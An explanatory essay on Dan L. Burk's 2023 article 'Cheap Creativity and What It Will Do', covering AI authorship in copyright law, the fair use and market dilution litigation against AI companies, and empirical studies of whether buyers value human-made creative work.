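# Dan L. Burk's "Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do": Copyright, Trademark and Machine-Made Works

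## What is the article, and why does it set aside AI authorship?

In *Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do* (2023), Dan L. Burk, an American professor of intellectual property law, argued that artificial intelligence changes the economics of creative work in a new way. Machine learning makes works cheap to create, whereas the printing press and the internet made them cheap to copy. He expected this to shift attention in intellectual property law from copyright and patent towards trademark and other rights that certify where a thing came from.

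Burk trained in microbiology and molecular biology before he turned to law, and he wrote on patents, copyright, biotechnology and electronic commerce. He was a founding member of the law faculty at the University of California, Irvine, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Dan L. Burk*. He died on 4 February 2024, less than seven months after the *Georgia Law Review* published the article (volume 57, page 1669), so he could not comment on most of the rulings and reports that now bear on it. Participants at a 2021 conference of intellectual property scholars had commented on an early version, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

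The title adapts that of "Cheap Speech and What It Will Do", which the law professor Eugene Volokh published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1995, when consumers were first getting onto the internet. Volokh predicted what would happen once anyone could distribute speech at almost no cost, and Burk extended the inquiry to cheap creation. Burk thought Volokh had got a good deal right but had missed some developments, including the rise of social media platforms and the collapse of the traditional media as gatekeepers. He expected similar surprises for his own forecast.

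The argument concerns three kinds of legal right. Copyright protects works such as books, songs, pictures and software against copying. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells buyers which business stands behind a product, and trademark law stops rivals from using a sign similar enough to mislead buyers. Burk calls patent and copyright "substantive" intellectual property because their defenders justify them as a way of changing what people create. The usual argument is that without exclusive rights, nobody would invest enough in works that cost a lot to make and little to copy. Trademark law has the more modest official purpose of helping buyers find a product again, such as a soft drink they liked, rather than rewarding whoever invented it.

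Burk's thesis is a chain of four claims. First, AI systems lower the cost of making the first version of a work or an invention. Second, their output, which Burk calls "synthetic creativity" whether or not the machine is "truly" creative, can stand in for what composers, illustrators or designers used to supply, so it displaces some of those people. Third, as machine-made works become ordinary, buyers attach more value to work they connect with a human maker, which is the main form "authenticity" takes in his argument. Fourth, because buyers often cannot tell from a picture or a song who or what made it, rights that certify origin become more important alongside rights that reward creation. These claims differ in kind, since the first is about what a technology costs and the third is a forecast of how people will feel about it.

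### The question Burk declined to ask

Copyright in the United States begins when an author fixes original expression in some lasting form, such as paper, canvas or a computer file. Expression is original if it comes from the author rather than from somebody else's work and shows a little creativity. It need not be new to the world. Copyright covers the particular expression, not the idea. In an example from Mark Lemley's *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), anyone may paint a comet over a beach at sunset, but each painter owns only their own brushstrokes, colours and composition. If a work has no author, it has no copyright, and anyone may copy it.

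By 2023, legal scholars had written a large literature on who should own songs written by software. Some wanted to name the software as author, and others wanted Congress to amend the statutes and assign the output to the user. Burk called the first idea absurd and the second "complex and probably unnecessary". He quoted with approval the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson's 1986 remark that only people "stuck in the doctrinal mud" could imagine a computer as an author. A machine needs no incentive, so a legal reward would be wasted on it. He thought courts already had the tools to sort out the claims of the people involved. He saw the ownership debate as a distraction from the harder question of what happens to human creators once a cheap substitute for them exists.

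Burk's answer on ownership is less clear than his tone suggests. He writes that current doctrine lets us "locate someone in whom such rights will vest", but he also endorses as very sensible law professor Daniel Gervais's view that works made with AI either have human authors or are in the public domain. The difference matters a great deal to a business that wants to stop others from copying its machine-made pictures.

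Burk's impatience came partly from his low opinion of the technology. He regarded "artificial intelligence" as a misnomer and preferred "pattern recognition software" or "statistical optimization systems", meaning programs that repeatedly fit a statistical model to data until it approaches a specified target. He considered thinking machines science fiction and judged machine learning unlikely ever to replace human creative input completely. Image systems in 2026 can produce a whole picture from a written description or repaint a user's photograph in the style of Van Gogh, as the lawsuits described in IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) illustrate. A machine-generated picture won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition in 2022, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). None of the four claims depends on Burk's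 low opinion of the machines, though, and more capable systems would strengthen the first two.

### Tracing a picture back to a person

The 2023 article does not analyse originality. Burk refers readers interested in authorship to his 2020 *Houston Law Review* article, "Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock". The earlier article consists of short imagined episodes in which Pollock, the American painter famous for dripping and flinging paint, does something in his studio and Burk works out whether the result has an author.

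Burk's method comes from tort and criminal law, where liability usually requires an act and a state of mind. Authorship has roughly the same two parts. The act is fixing expression in a medium, and the mental part is conceiving that expression. A person is an author if a legally significant chain of causes leads from their mind to the finished object. Every painting has innumerable causes, including the crayons the painter owned as a child, so courts have to choose which one counts, much as they pick the "proximate" cause of an injury in an accident case. Burk accepted that policy would influence the choice.

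In Burk's examples, Pollock is plainly the author of a canvas when he daubs paint on it with care. He is still the author when he flings the paint and cannot know where each drop will land, because he meant to make a painting, meant chance to play a part in it, and accepted the result. If he leaves a window open by accident and the wind knocks over some cans and splatters a canvas, that canvas has no author, because nobody conceived it. If he opens the window on purpose on a blustery day, hoping for exactly this, he is the author and the wind is his tool, even though the splatter might look the same.

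Burk found old cases supporting both sides of the line. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a dispute over mezzotint prints, the court suggested that an artist can make an accidental effect his own by adopting it. In *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder*, the court refused to protect the small differences between a plastic Uncle Sam figure and the metal coin bank it copied, because they resulted from the properties of the plastic rather than from artistic choice.

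Suppose someone types "a comet over a beach at sunset" into an image generator and keeps one of the four pictures. The user is at least one cause of the file's existence, because the request started the machine. The mental part of authorship is harder to assess. The user conceived of a comet, a beach and a time of day, but the shape of the waves, the palette and the angle of view came from a trained model and a random starting value. By the reasoning about flung paint, the user may still be the author, having wanted a picture, expected surprises and accepted one of them. By the reasoning about the plastic figure, those details belong to the material. The model's developers have a weaker claim than the user, since none of them had this picture in mind. If the user paints over half of the image by hand, authorship of that half is easy to decide. For the rest, Burk's method shows where the disagreement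 lies but does not settle it, because a court could reasonably call either the prompt or the model the proximate cause.

### What American law has decided since

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the simplest test case when he applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system as its only author. Thaler told the lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the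 ruling in place without endorsing it.

Burk would have been content with that, since the judges read the existing statute and needed no new theory. But Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, and the court expressly declined to decide how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool, as IP & Media Law Updates points out.

Two months before the ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office, the agency that registers copyrights, had addressed that question in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The report followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, and the Office agreed with Burk on the main point, that existing law can resolve these questions without new legislation. An author who uses AI as an aid keeps full protection, while purely machine-generated material gets none. For works in between, the Office considers the facts of each case and protects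 human expression that remains perceptible in the output. Prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count as the author, at least with the technology generally available at the time.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* describes how the Office illustrated this with a generated picture of a cat. The picture contained some of what the prompt asked for, but also a breed, a pose, a facial expression and a stray human hand that the prompt never mentioned. In Burk's terms, the Office treats the model like the plastic in the coin-bank case and not like paint leaving Pollock's brush.

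Jason Allen is challenging that position in court. He made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", the picture that won in Colorado, with more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney and further work in Photoshop. He sued in September 2024, after the Office refused registration. His argument resembles Burk's point about flung paint: photographers own their pictures even when chance or the camera surprises them, so the Office should not demand precise control from people who use AI. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office replies that prompting is closer to proposing an idea than to expressing one, that effort, however great, is not authorship, and that Midjourney builds its images partly from random noise. The Office would have registered Allen's Photoshop edits if he had disclaimed the rest, but he declined.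 Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026, and Allen was still waiting for a decision when Romano Law wrote about the case in July.

A second suit may have stronger facts. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI tool render the photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*. He sued in May 2026 after the Office repeatedly refused to register the result. His photograph is visible in it, so it is hard to say what the Office would want him to disclaim. However, both men rely on administrative law, and according to IP & Media Law Updates, winning might only require the Office to examine each work more closely.

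Burk's confidence has therefore held up for works that no human claims to have made. For works made by prompting, the only general answer so far comes from an agency, which says that nobody owns the picture if the person did nothing except type prompts. That fits the public-domain half of Burk's view but fits badly with his assurance that the law can find someone to hold the rights.

### Lemley's objection

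Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had written a book on patents with Burk, accepts the economic premise and cites Burk for it, but disagrees with him about the state of the doctrine. Lemley also represents Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in copyright litigation, and says that his opinions are his own. He argues that copyright protects expression and leaves ideas free because expression used to be the laborious part. When a person uses a generator, the person supplies the idea and the machine does the labour of expressing it, so the human contribution is mostly of the kind that copyright excludes, and the expression, which copyright was meant to reward, has no human author.

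Lemley would give some protection to people who write detailed and inventive prompts, but he expects it to be extremely thin, and it would also be hard to enforce. A plaintiff who cannot prove copying directly usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and made something substantially similar. If the plaintiff's creativity lies in the prompt, a resemblance between two pictures is weak evidence that anyone copied the prompt, because a machine supplied the expression. Most generators also add a random element, so the same prompt can produce different pictures.

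In a footnote, Lemley criticizes Burk by name. He argues that treating AI as a tool like a paintbrush, as Burk did in 2020, understates what the systems can already do. He also thinks it does not solve the problem of creativity, because Burk still has to pick the human closest to the work and call that person the author. This is a little unfair to the Pollock article, which allows that some works have no author, but it is a fair criticism of the sentence about always finding someone in whom the rights will vest.

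Lemley also doubts that a rule of no ownership can last, because companies will press for rights in AI-made works as those works become valuable. British law already treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, and he reads a 2023 decision of the Beijing Internet Court as taking the same approach. If the United States keeps denying ownership, he expects copyright to "slide into irrelevance" as more creative work involves AI. Burk also thought copyright would lose ground, though he didn't predict irrelevance, and he based his conclusion on the cost of making things rather than on the law of authorship.

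## Does copyright still need to reward creation when machines make it cheap?

Burk expects copyright to become less important. His argument starts from the usual justification for copyright, which is that some works cost a lot to create and little to copy. If anyone may copy a new novel, rival sellers push its price down towards the cost of a copy, and the author never earns enough to make up for the months spent writing. An author who foresees this does not write the book. Economists call this the appropriability problem, and copyright is the standard remedy because it lets the author legally stop copying that no physical barrier would prevent.

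Burk treated the need for copyright as a product of technology. He saw no real need for it when scribes copied books by hand, because the time and labour involved made copies scarce and expensive. The printing press made copies cheaper, although printers still had to pay for equipment, storage and transport. Computers and the internet then removed most of those costs. Each step widened the gap between the cost of creating a work and the cost of copying it, which strengthened the case for exclusive rights. Patents have a similar rationale. Discovering a drug and getting it past regulators is expensive, but a competitor can copy the finished compound cheaply.

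Exclusive rights encourage authors to create works, but they also make those works more expensive, keep some people from using them and restrict what others may say or build. Legal scholars call this the incentive-access dilemma. Society gains only if the extra works are worth more than the lost access, and both are hard to measure. Burk doubted that anyone had shown a gain. He called the evidence that intellectual property provides successful incentives "equivocal at best" and thought that support for it rested partly on "ideology and faith". He accepted the conventional account of incentives only to examine how AI would affect it.

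### Removing the cost, and the composer

Copying costs were already close to zero, so AI could hardly lower them further. When the first version is also cheap to make, its maker has less money to recover and needs less legal protection to recover it. Burk saw this as at least a partial solution to the incentive-access dilemma, since the public could have new works with fewer restrictions on access.

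The same saving removes people from the process. In Burk's example, a film producer who needs a score no longer hires a composer, because software can learn the patterns of existing scores and generate one to specification. Software might also take over camera work, editing, sound mixing and perhaps scriptwriting. He compared this to the way rayon, a synthetic fibre, replaced silk in many products without being better in every respect.

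The producer's costs have fallen, so the producer needs less of an incentive from copyright. The composer's time costs as much as before, but demand for it has fallen. The claim that AI reduces the need for copyright incentives is accurate for machine-made scores, but it does not help the composer.

Burk did not expect patent and copyright to fall out of use, because cheap copying will remain a concern. His drug example suggests why, since clinical trials are still expensive even when software proposes a promising molecule cheaply, and a competitor who copies the approved drug avoids paying for them.

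### The arithmetic of a substitute

The figures in this example are illustrative and not Burk's. A novel costs $10,000 to write and $0.10 a copy to reproduce, and 20,000 people will buy it at $1. With copyright, the author collects $20,000 and spends $2,000 on copies. The remaining $18,000 more than covers the $10,000 cost of writing, so the book is worth writing. With free copying, competition drives the price down to about $0.10, the author has nothing left to cover the cost of writing, and nobody writes the book. Copyright also creates the access problem, because a reader who would pay only $0.50 goes without the book even though another copy would cost just $0.10.

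Now suppose a machine can produce a comparable novel for $50. Each sale at $1 leaves 90 cents after copying costs, so the seller recovers the $50 after 56 sales. If such substitutes take 60% of the human author's buyers, the remaining 8,000 bring in $7,200 after copying costs. That is less than the $10,000 needed, so the author does not write the book, even though no one would have copied it. The author needs 11,112 sales at $1 to break even, so losing more than about 44% of the buyers would make the book unprofitable.

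The author could still avoid a loss by charging the 8,000 loyal buyers $1.35, if they will pay that much more for a book by a person. Alternatively, the author could use the machine too and bring the cost of writing below $7,200.

A right against copying does not protect an author against substitutes. Copyright stops a rival from selling the author's own novel for 10 cents, but the rival may sell a different novel of the same kind at any price. The example assumes a fixed number of buyers, and the author's losses would be smaller if cheap novels attracted new readers.

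### Can copyright reach the substitutes after all?

Authors suing AI companies have looked for that protection in copyright anyway. The companies did copy their books to train the models, though Burk's article does not discuss whether training infringes copyright. The companies' main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The authors' theory of market dilution concerns the fourth factor. They argue that training causes a harm copyright recognises when the model's output crowds their books out of the market, even if that output copies nothing.

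In June 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California took opposite views of the theory within two days. Judge William Alsup ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The authors conceded that Anthropic's model, Claude, had not given the public copies of their books or infringing imitations, but argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed that they were right and held that it made no difference. He compared their complaint to objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well", and wrote that the Copyright Act does not exist to protect authors from competition.

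Alsup did rule against Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The company settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, and according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement covers only its past liability for pirated works. So authors were paid for the books Anthropic pirated, not for any readers they might lose to its model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He started from the view Burk had doubted, that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, and concluded that fair use should not normally cover copying that badly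 damages their ability to earn money from their work. He thought ordinary romance and spy novels could lose many of their readers, while *The Catcher in the Rye* would probably keep its readers.

Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling bound only them. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* reported that he expected authors with better evidence of market harm to win often.

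The two judges disagreed less about economics than about which harms count, since Alsup was willing to assume a flood of competing works. The authors' best argument is that the company copied their books, that the copying made the competing product possible, and that the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of the use on their market. The best reply is that copyright protects expression, so the law permits competition from a new romance novel that takes none of an earlier author's expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market. The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour broad fair use, adds that courts could not confine a dilution rule to AI.

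Both groups made these arguments in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines suits by news publishers, authors and others in a federal court in New York. Outsiders have filed 56 briefs in the case, 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. At least 44 address dilution, according to a count cited in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang, who writes for the Authors Alliance, reported no ruling on fair use as of 20 November 2026.

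The Copyright Office endorsed the plaintiffs' theory in its May 2025 report on AI training, as Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. A federal appeals court also rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, according to Madigan (2026) in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Ross sold a legal research tool that competed directly with Thomson Reuters, a much closer rivalry than that between a novelist and a general-purpose chatbot.

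Even a victory for the plaintiffs would leave most of the problem in the numerical example unsolved. Companies would be liable for the copying done in training, and Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, accept that an author whose book was never copied would have no claim, however many readers that author lost. A company that trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could lawfully flood the market. Chhabria expected companies to pay for licences and carry on where the fair use defence fails. The novelist in the example would need a licence fee of $2,800 to break even.

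### What has happened to human creators

Stock photography offers the clearest test of displacement. In December 2022 a large marketplace announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them, but kept them out of some markets, including images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a market and compared changes in open markets with those in closed ones. This "difference-in-differences" design separates the effect of AI from trends that affected the whole platform.

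Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave newer estimates from the same marketplace. Image production rose by 136% and total sales by 82%. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, the number of artists producing them by 29%, and their output by 15%. So AI images brought in new business and took existing business from human artists. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, since the earlier draft put the rise in total sales at only 39%.

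The result is especially relevant to Burk because buyers could see which images were machine-made and bought them anyway, and because the platform sets a uniform price for images, so a photographer who lost customers could not charge the others more. Goldberg and Lam found smaller losses of human-made work in pictures of people, for which the platform requires a signed release from the person shown, than in other subjects.

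Artists on Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, also cut back. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) followed established creators who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly less. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next. Illustrators whose favourite franchises attracted more AI images cut their uploads more, which suggests that competition was part of the cause.

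New e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) sampled more than 330,000 titles and ran an AI detector on over 50,000 of them. The share with detected AI text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025. Books with detected AI text attracted fewer readers and lower ratings than human-written ones, partly because less successful authors were more likely to use AI.

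Readers still gained a little. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025, or between 3% and 10% under other assumptions about how closely books substitute for one another. Authors who were already publishing before the surge in AI books released more books from 2024 than they had before. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast this with the findings on images.

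They also found that annual copyright registrations for literary works rose only slightly between 2020 and 2024, from 152,000 to 156,000. This fits Burk's view that cheap works need little legal encouragement, but only loosely, because copyright does not depend on registration and many self-published authors never register.

Income from books can grow more slowly than the number of books released. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied a major publisher's sales records for 14,419 mostly self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI accounted for 20% of the sample and 11.3% of the revenue. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 9-fold.

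Those multiples overstate the increase in new books. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so its catalogue starts almost empty, and even a constant rate of release would have multiplied it by 13 over the period. A better comparison in the same study uses launch revenue, which is what each book earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days or so on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, average launch revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI text had arrived last in that genre and was least common there.

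Chakrabarty and colleagues are right to call these results associational, since genres differ in many ways and revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, before it fell. Their study still provides the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*. It also fits Reimers and Waldfogel's result, since established authors can publish more books while each one earns less. Burk's forecast of displacement therefore has good support in stock images, but in genre fiction the visible change is lower earnings per book, not large numbers of authors leaving.

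Yang and Zhang cite evidence that prices for AI art projects fell by about 32% after a ruling that denied copyright. If that is right, buyers had been paying partly for exclusivity, and who owns AI output, a question Burk brushed aside, matters commercially. But the drop barely weakens his claim about incentives, because a picture that costs almost nothing to generate is still worth generating at two-thirds of the old price.

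### Attention stays scarce

Burk's cost argument omits the expense of attracting readers, which machines do not remove. Readers have limited time, and a bestseller list has the same number of places however many books come out. When anyone can produce a novel for $50, an author may have to spend far more than that to get anyone to read it. Suppose the seller of a machine-made novel spends $10,000 on advertising. If anyone may copy the book, a rival can wait for the campaign to work and then sell the same text for 10 cents. The appropriability problem returns, this time for promotion instead of writing, and copyright would again serve a purpose, though paying for advertising is a much less appealing reason to restrict access to books than paying for authorship.

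Some evidence supports this worry. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that illustrations lost viewers' attention after the image generator appeared. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service in which books compete for the same pool of borrowing. Chhabria, quoted in Publishers Weekly, worried that AI books could stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". But total sales on the stock-image marketplace grew, so attention is not completely fixed.

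The objection weakens Burk's claim that cheap creation reduces the need for exclusive rights, but it partly supports his larger conclusion. Readers facing 300,000 new e-books a month will often look for a name they already know. An author with a following therefore has more to fear from misuse of their name than from copying of an old book, and protecting names is closer to trademark law's purpose than to copyright's.

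## Will buyers pay more for work made by people?

An author who cannot match a machine on price may still be able to charge more for work because a person made it. Burk expected demand for human work to grow, basing his forecast on what happened when factories replaced craftsmen. Machine-made goods fascinated people at first, but once they became ordinary, buyers began to prize handmade things, which were scarcer and less regular. Jagged edges and stray thumbprints, once considered defects, became signs that a person had made the thing.

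Burk's main example is the Victorian designer William Morris, who with his associates rejected factory goods as soulless and returned to the methods of medieval and Renaissance artisans. Their firm, Morris & Co., began with commissions for individual clients and later sold hand-crafted furniture and block-printed wallpaper to the middle classes. Its popularity contributed to the Arts and Crafts movement in Europe and the United States. Burk saw the same reaction in the taste for craft beer, local vegetables and restored old houses, and he noted that people often prefer the artisan's version even when the factory's is as good or better. He expected less of this in technical products, where performance matters most, but he didn't rule it out, given phrases such as "German engineering".

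He also drew on two earlier writers on copying. The German critic Walter Benjamin argued in 1935 that a photograph of an artwork lacks the original's "aura", which comes from its unique history in a particular time and place. John Perry Barlow, a digital activist, wrote in *Wired* in 1994 that exclusive rights would become harder to enforce as copying spread, so creators would have to earn money from their audience's experience instead. A concert, for example, gives its audience an experience that a recording of it can't.

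Benjamin and Barlow were writing about copies of things that people had made. Burk extended their reasoning to what he called "mechanical inception", in which a machine produces the first version too. Printers can reproduce a Rembrandt down to the brushstrokes without lowering the value of the painting. Software can now make new pictures in Rembrandt's style, which some critics call "zombie art". Burk considered these less authentic than a cheap poster, because the poster at least shows a picture that Rembrandt painted. He also cited the 2022 backlash against images from a system trained on the drawings of Kim Jung Gi, a comic artist who had recently died. Fans rejected the images as an insult to his legacy.

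Benjamin contrasted a unique original with its copies. Moving from copying to inception is a bigger step than it looks, because a generated picture may also be unique. Nobody else need ever receive the same one. Uniqueness therefore cannot explain why a buyer would prefer the human picture, and a buyer who does prefer it must care who made it.

### What makes a thing authentic

Burk thought that people give an object authenticity through the stories and relationships they connect with it, rather than finding it in the object itself. Modern life surrounds people with identical goods and weakens their ties to a place or a community, so they use possessions to show themselves and others who they are. A handmade chair suits this purpose well because its owner can talk about who made it and how.

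Burk illustrated the point with "New York" bagels made in Palm Beach, Florida. A baker there can match the flavour and texture, follow the same method, and even use water treated to resemble New York's. The bagels are then authentic in their ingredients and method, but some customers will still think them fake simply because they don't come from New York, though they could never taste the difference. The same may be true of a generated song. A listener who wanted a song by a person has been cheated, even if one who cares only about the sound has no complaint.

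Mass-produced goods can also count as authentic. A politician who eats at McDonald's shows voters unpretentious tastes like their own, although people who value unprocessed food would call the meal inauthentic. Families also make branded products part of their holiday traditions. Burk concluded that the nature of the object is "largely irrelevant" to its authenticity.

That conclusion weakens his forecast. If a hamburger from a global chain can be authentic, so can a machine-made song once a couple has danced to it at their wedding. Cheap creation could then increase the demand for authenticity without increasing the demand for human makers. Burk partly recognized this, conceding that some listeners just want more music in the style of Mozart or the Rolling Stones and don't mind where it comes from, that Elvis imitators can sometimes make a modest living, and that some consumers might prefer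 machine-made goods. He did not estimate how large any of these groups would be.

### Where the comparison with crafts is weak

Morris's success shows that handmade goods can find buyers in an industrial economy, but it doesn't show that most of the people who lost their trades to factories found craft work again. Burk gives no figures for jobs or earnings in the revived crafts, and a market for hand-printed wallpaper can flourish while most households buy the factory kind. The size of the market for human-made work matters more than its existence to a composer deciding whether to stay in the profession.

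Morris's customers also knew whose wallpaper they were buying. The economist Alex Imas observes in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that before industrialisation it was difficult to separate a shirt from its weaver or a loaf from its baker. A digital picture carries no sign of its maker unless somebody adds one, and software can add one too. Columbia Business School describes an experiment that used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. In a pretest, people generally could not tell which were which, even when they felt strongly that they could.

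Music listeners make the same mistake. The French streaming service Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Among those who used streaming services, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track in their libraries. The gap is wide, although the two groups are different people and a single track was enough to count.

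People also tend to assume that a person made whatever they like. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 34 participants preferred the AI-generated track to the human one when the music was calm, and 32 of those 34 believed that a human had composed it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports the same tendency for pictures. Buyers who sincerely prefer human work can therefore pay for machine-made work, because they see no reason to check who made it.

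### Preferences without labels

Blind comparisons hide who made each work, so they measure whether people like the work itself. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used one to test a case close to Burk's zombie Rembrandts. Writers with graduate training in creative writing and three AI models each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs.

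When the models worked only from instructions and examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number means a preference for the human writing. General readers leaned towards the AI, with a ratio of 1.82. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, both groups preferred the AI's writing. Trained readers chose its passage for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%.

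This extra training and 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, roughly 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out the cost of turning the raw text into a novel, and readers can tell little from a 450-word passage about whether a plot holds together. But the models came from 2024, and the result gives human writers no reason to count on readers preferring their prose when nobody tells them who wrote it.

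### What a label changes

If people prefer human work because of its origin, their opinion of the same work should change when they learn where it came from. Raj, Berg and Seamans found such a change in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Readers gave a passage lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Perceived authenticity, the mechanism Burk proposed, accounted for at least part of the effect. The penalty for AI help is a problem for human authors, since many of them now use it.

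A smaller experiment suggests that a human label may add value, rather than an AI label reducing it. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 participants rated pieces of music under different labels. Average liking was 3.15 for music labelled as coming from soundtracks, 2.87 for music labelled as AI-generated, and 2.89 for music with no label. The soundtrack label's advantage is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. However, "soundtrack" suggests a professional film composer as well as a human one, so part of the advantage may come from prestige.

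### What people will pay

People can rate a work, or say they would pay more for it, without spending any money. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but two experiments with real money found no such premium.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, recruited 654 Americans and showed them a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. Everyone then read the same story, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style. Half were told that ChatGPT wrote it, and the rest believed Brown did. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

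The AI label lowered the story's quality ratings by 0.28 of a standard deviation, with some of the largest falls in authenticity and literary merit, but it made almost no difference to what people would pay. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, which is well within chance, and the group shown the AI label was willing to work about as long as the other. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label did not significantly change what these people offered either. The researchers asked when readers were already halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. The label might matter more when someone is deciding whether to start.

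Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI working alone made other games. Buyers could pay up to a dollar to play a game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games designed by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's.

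Telling buyers who had designed each game barely changed this. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers who were not told could not guess the designer, and most of those who were told remembered correctly, so inattention does not explain the result. However, an AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between a human's ideas and a machine's, which differs from choosing between Morris's wallpaper and a factory's.

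Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their result extends to markets with stars, such as music and books, and they allow that buyers might prefer human work if they knew the maker. That is probably the best defence of Burk against both experiments. Authenticity in his sense needs a story that the buyer can use, and a label gives only one fact about origin. People also hang wallpaper where guests can see it, whereas Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their participants chose in private, with nobody to impress. But their readers had Brown's biography, which is a story of sorts, and they still paid no more for a work they thought was his.

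### Could a premium replace lost sales?

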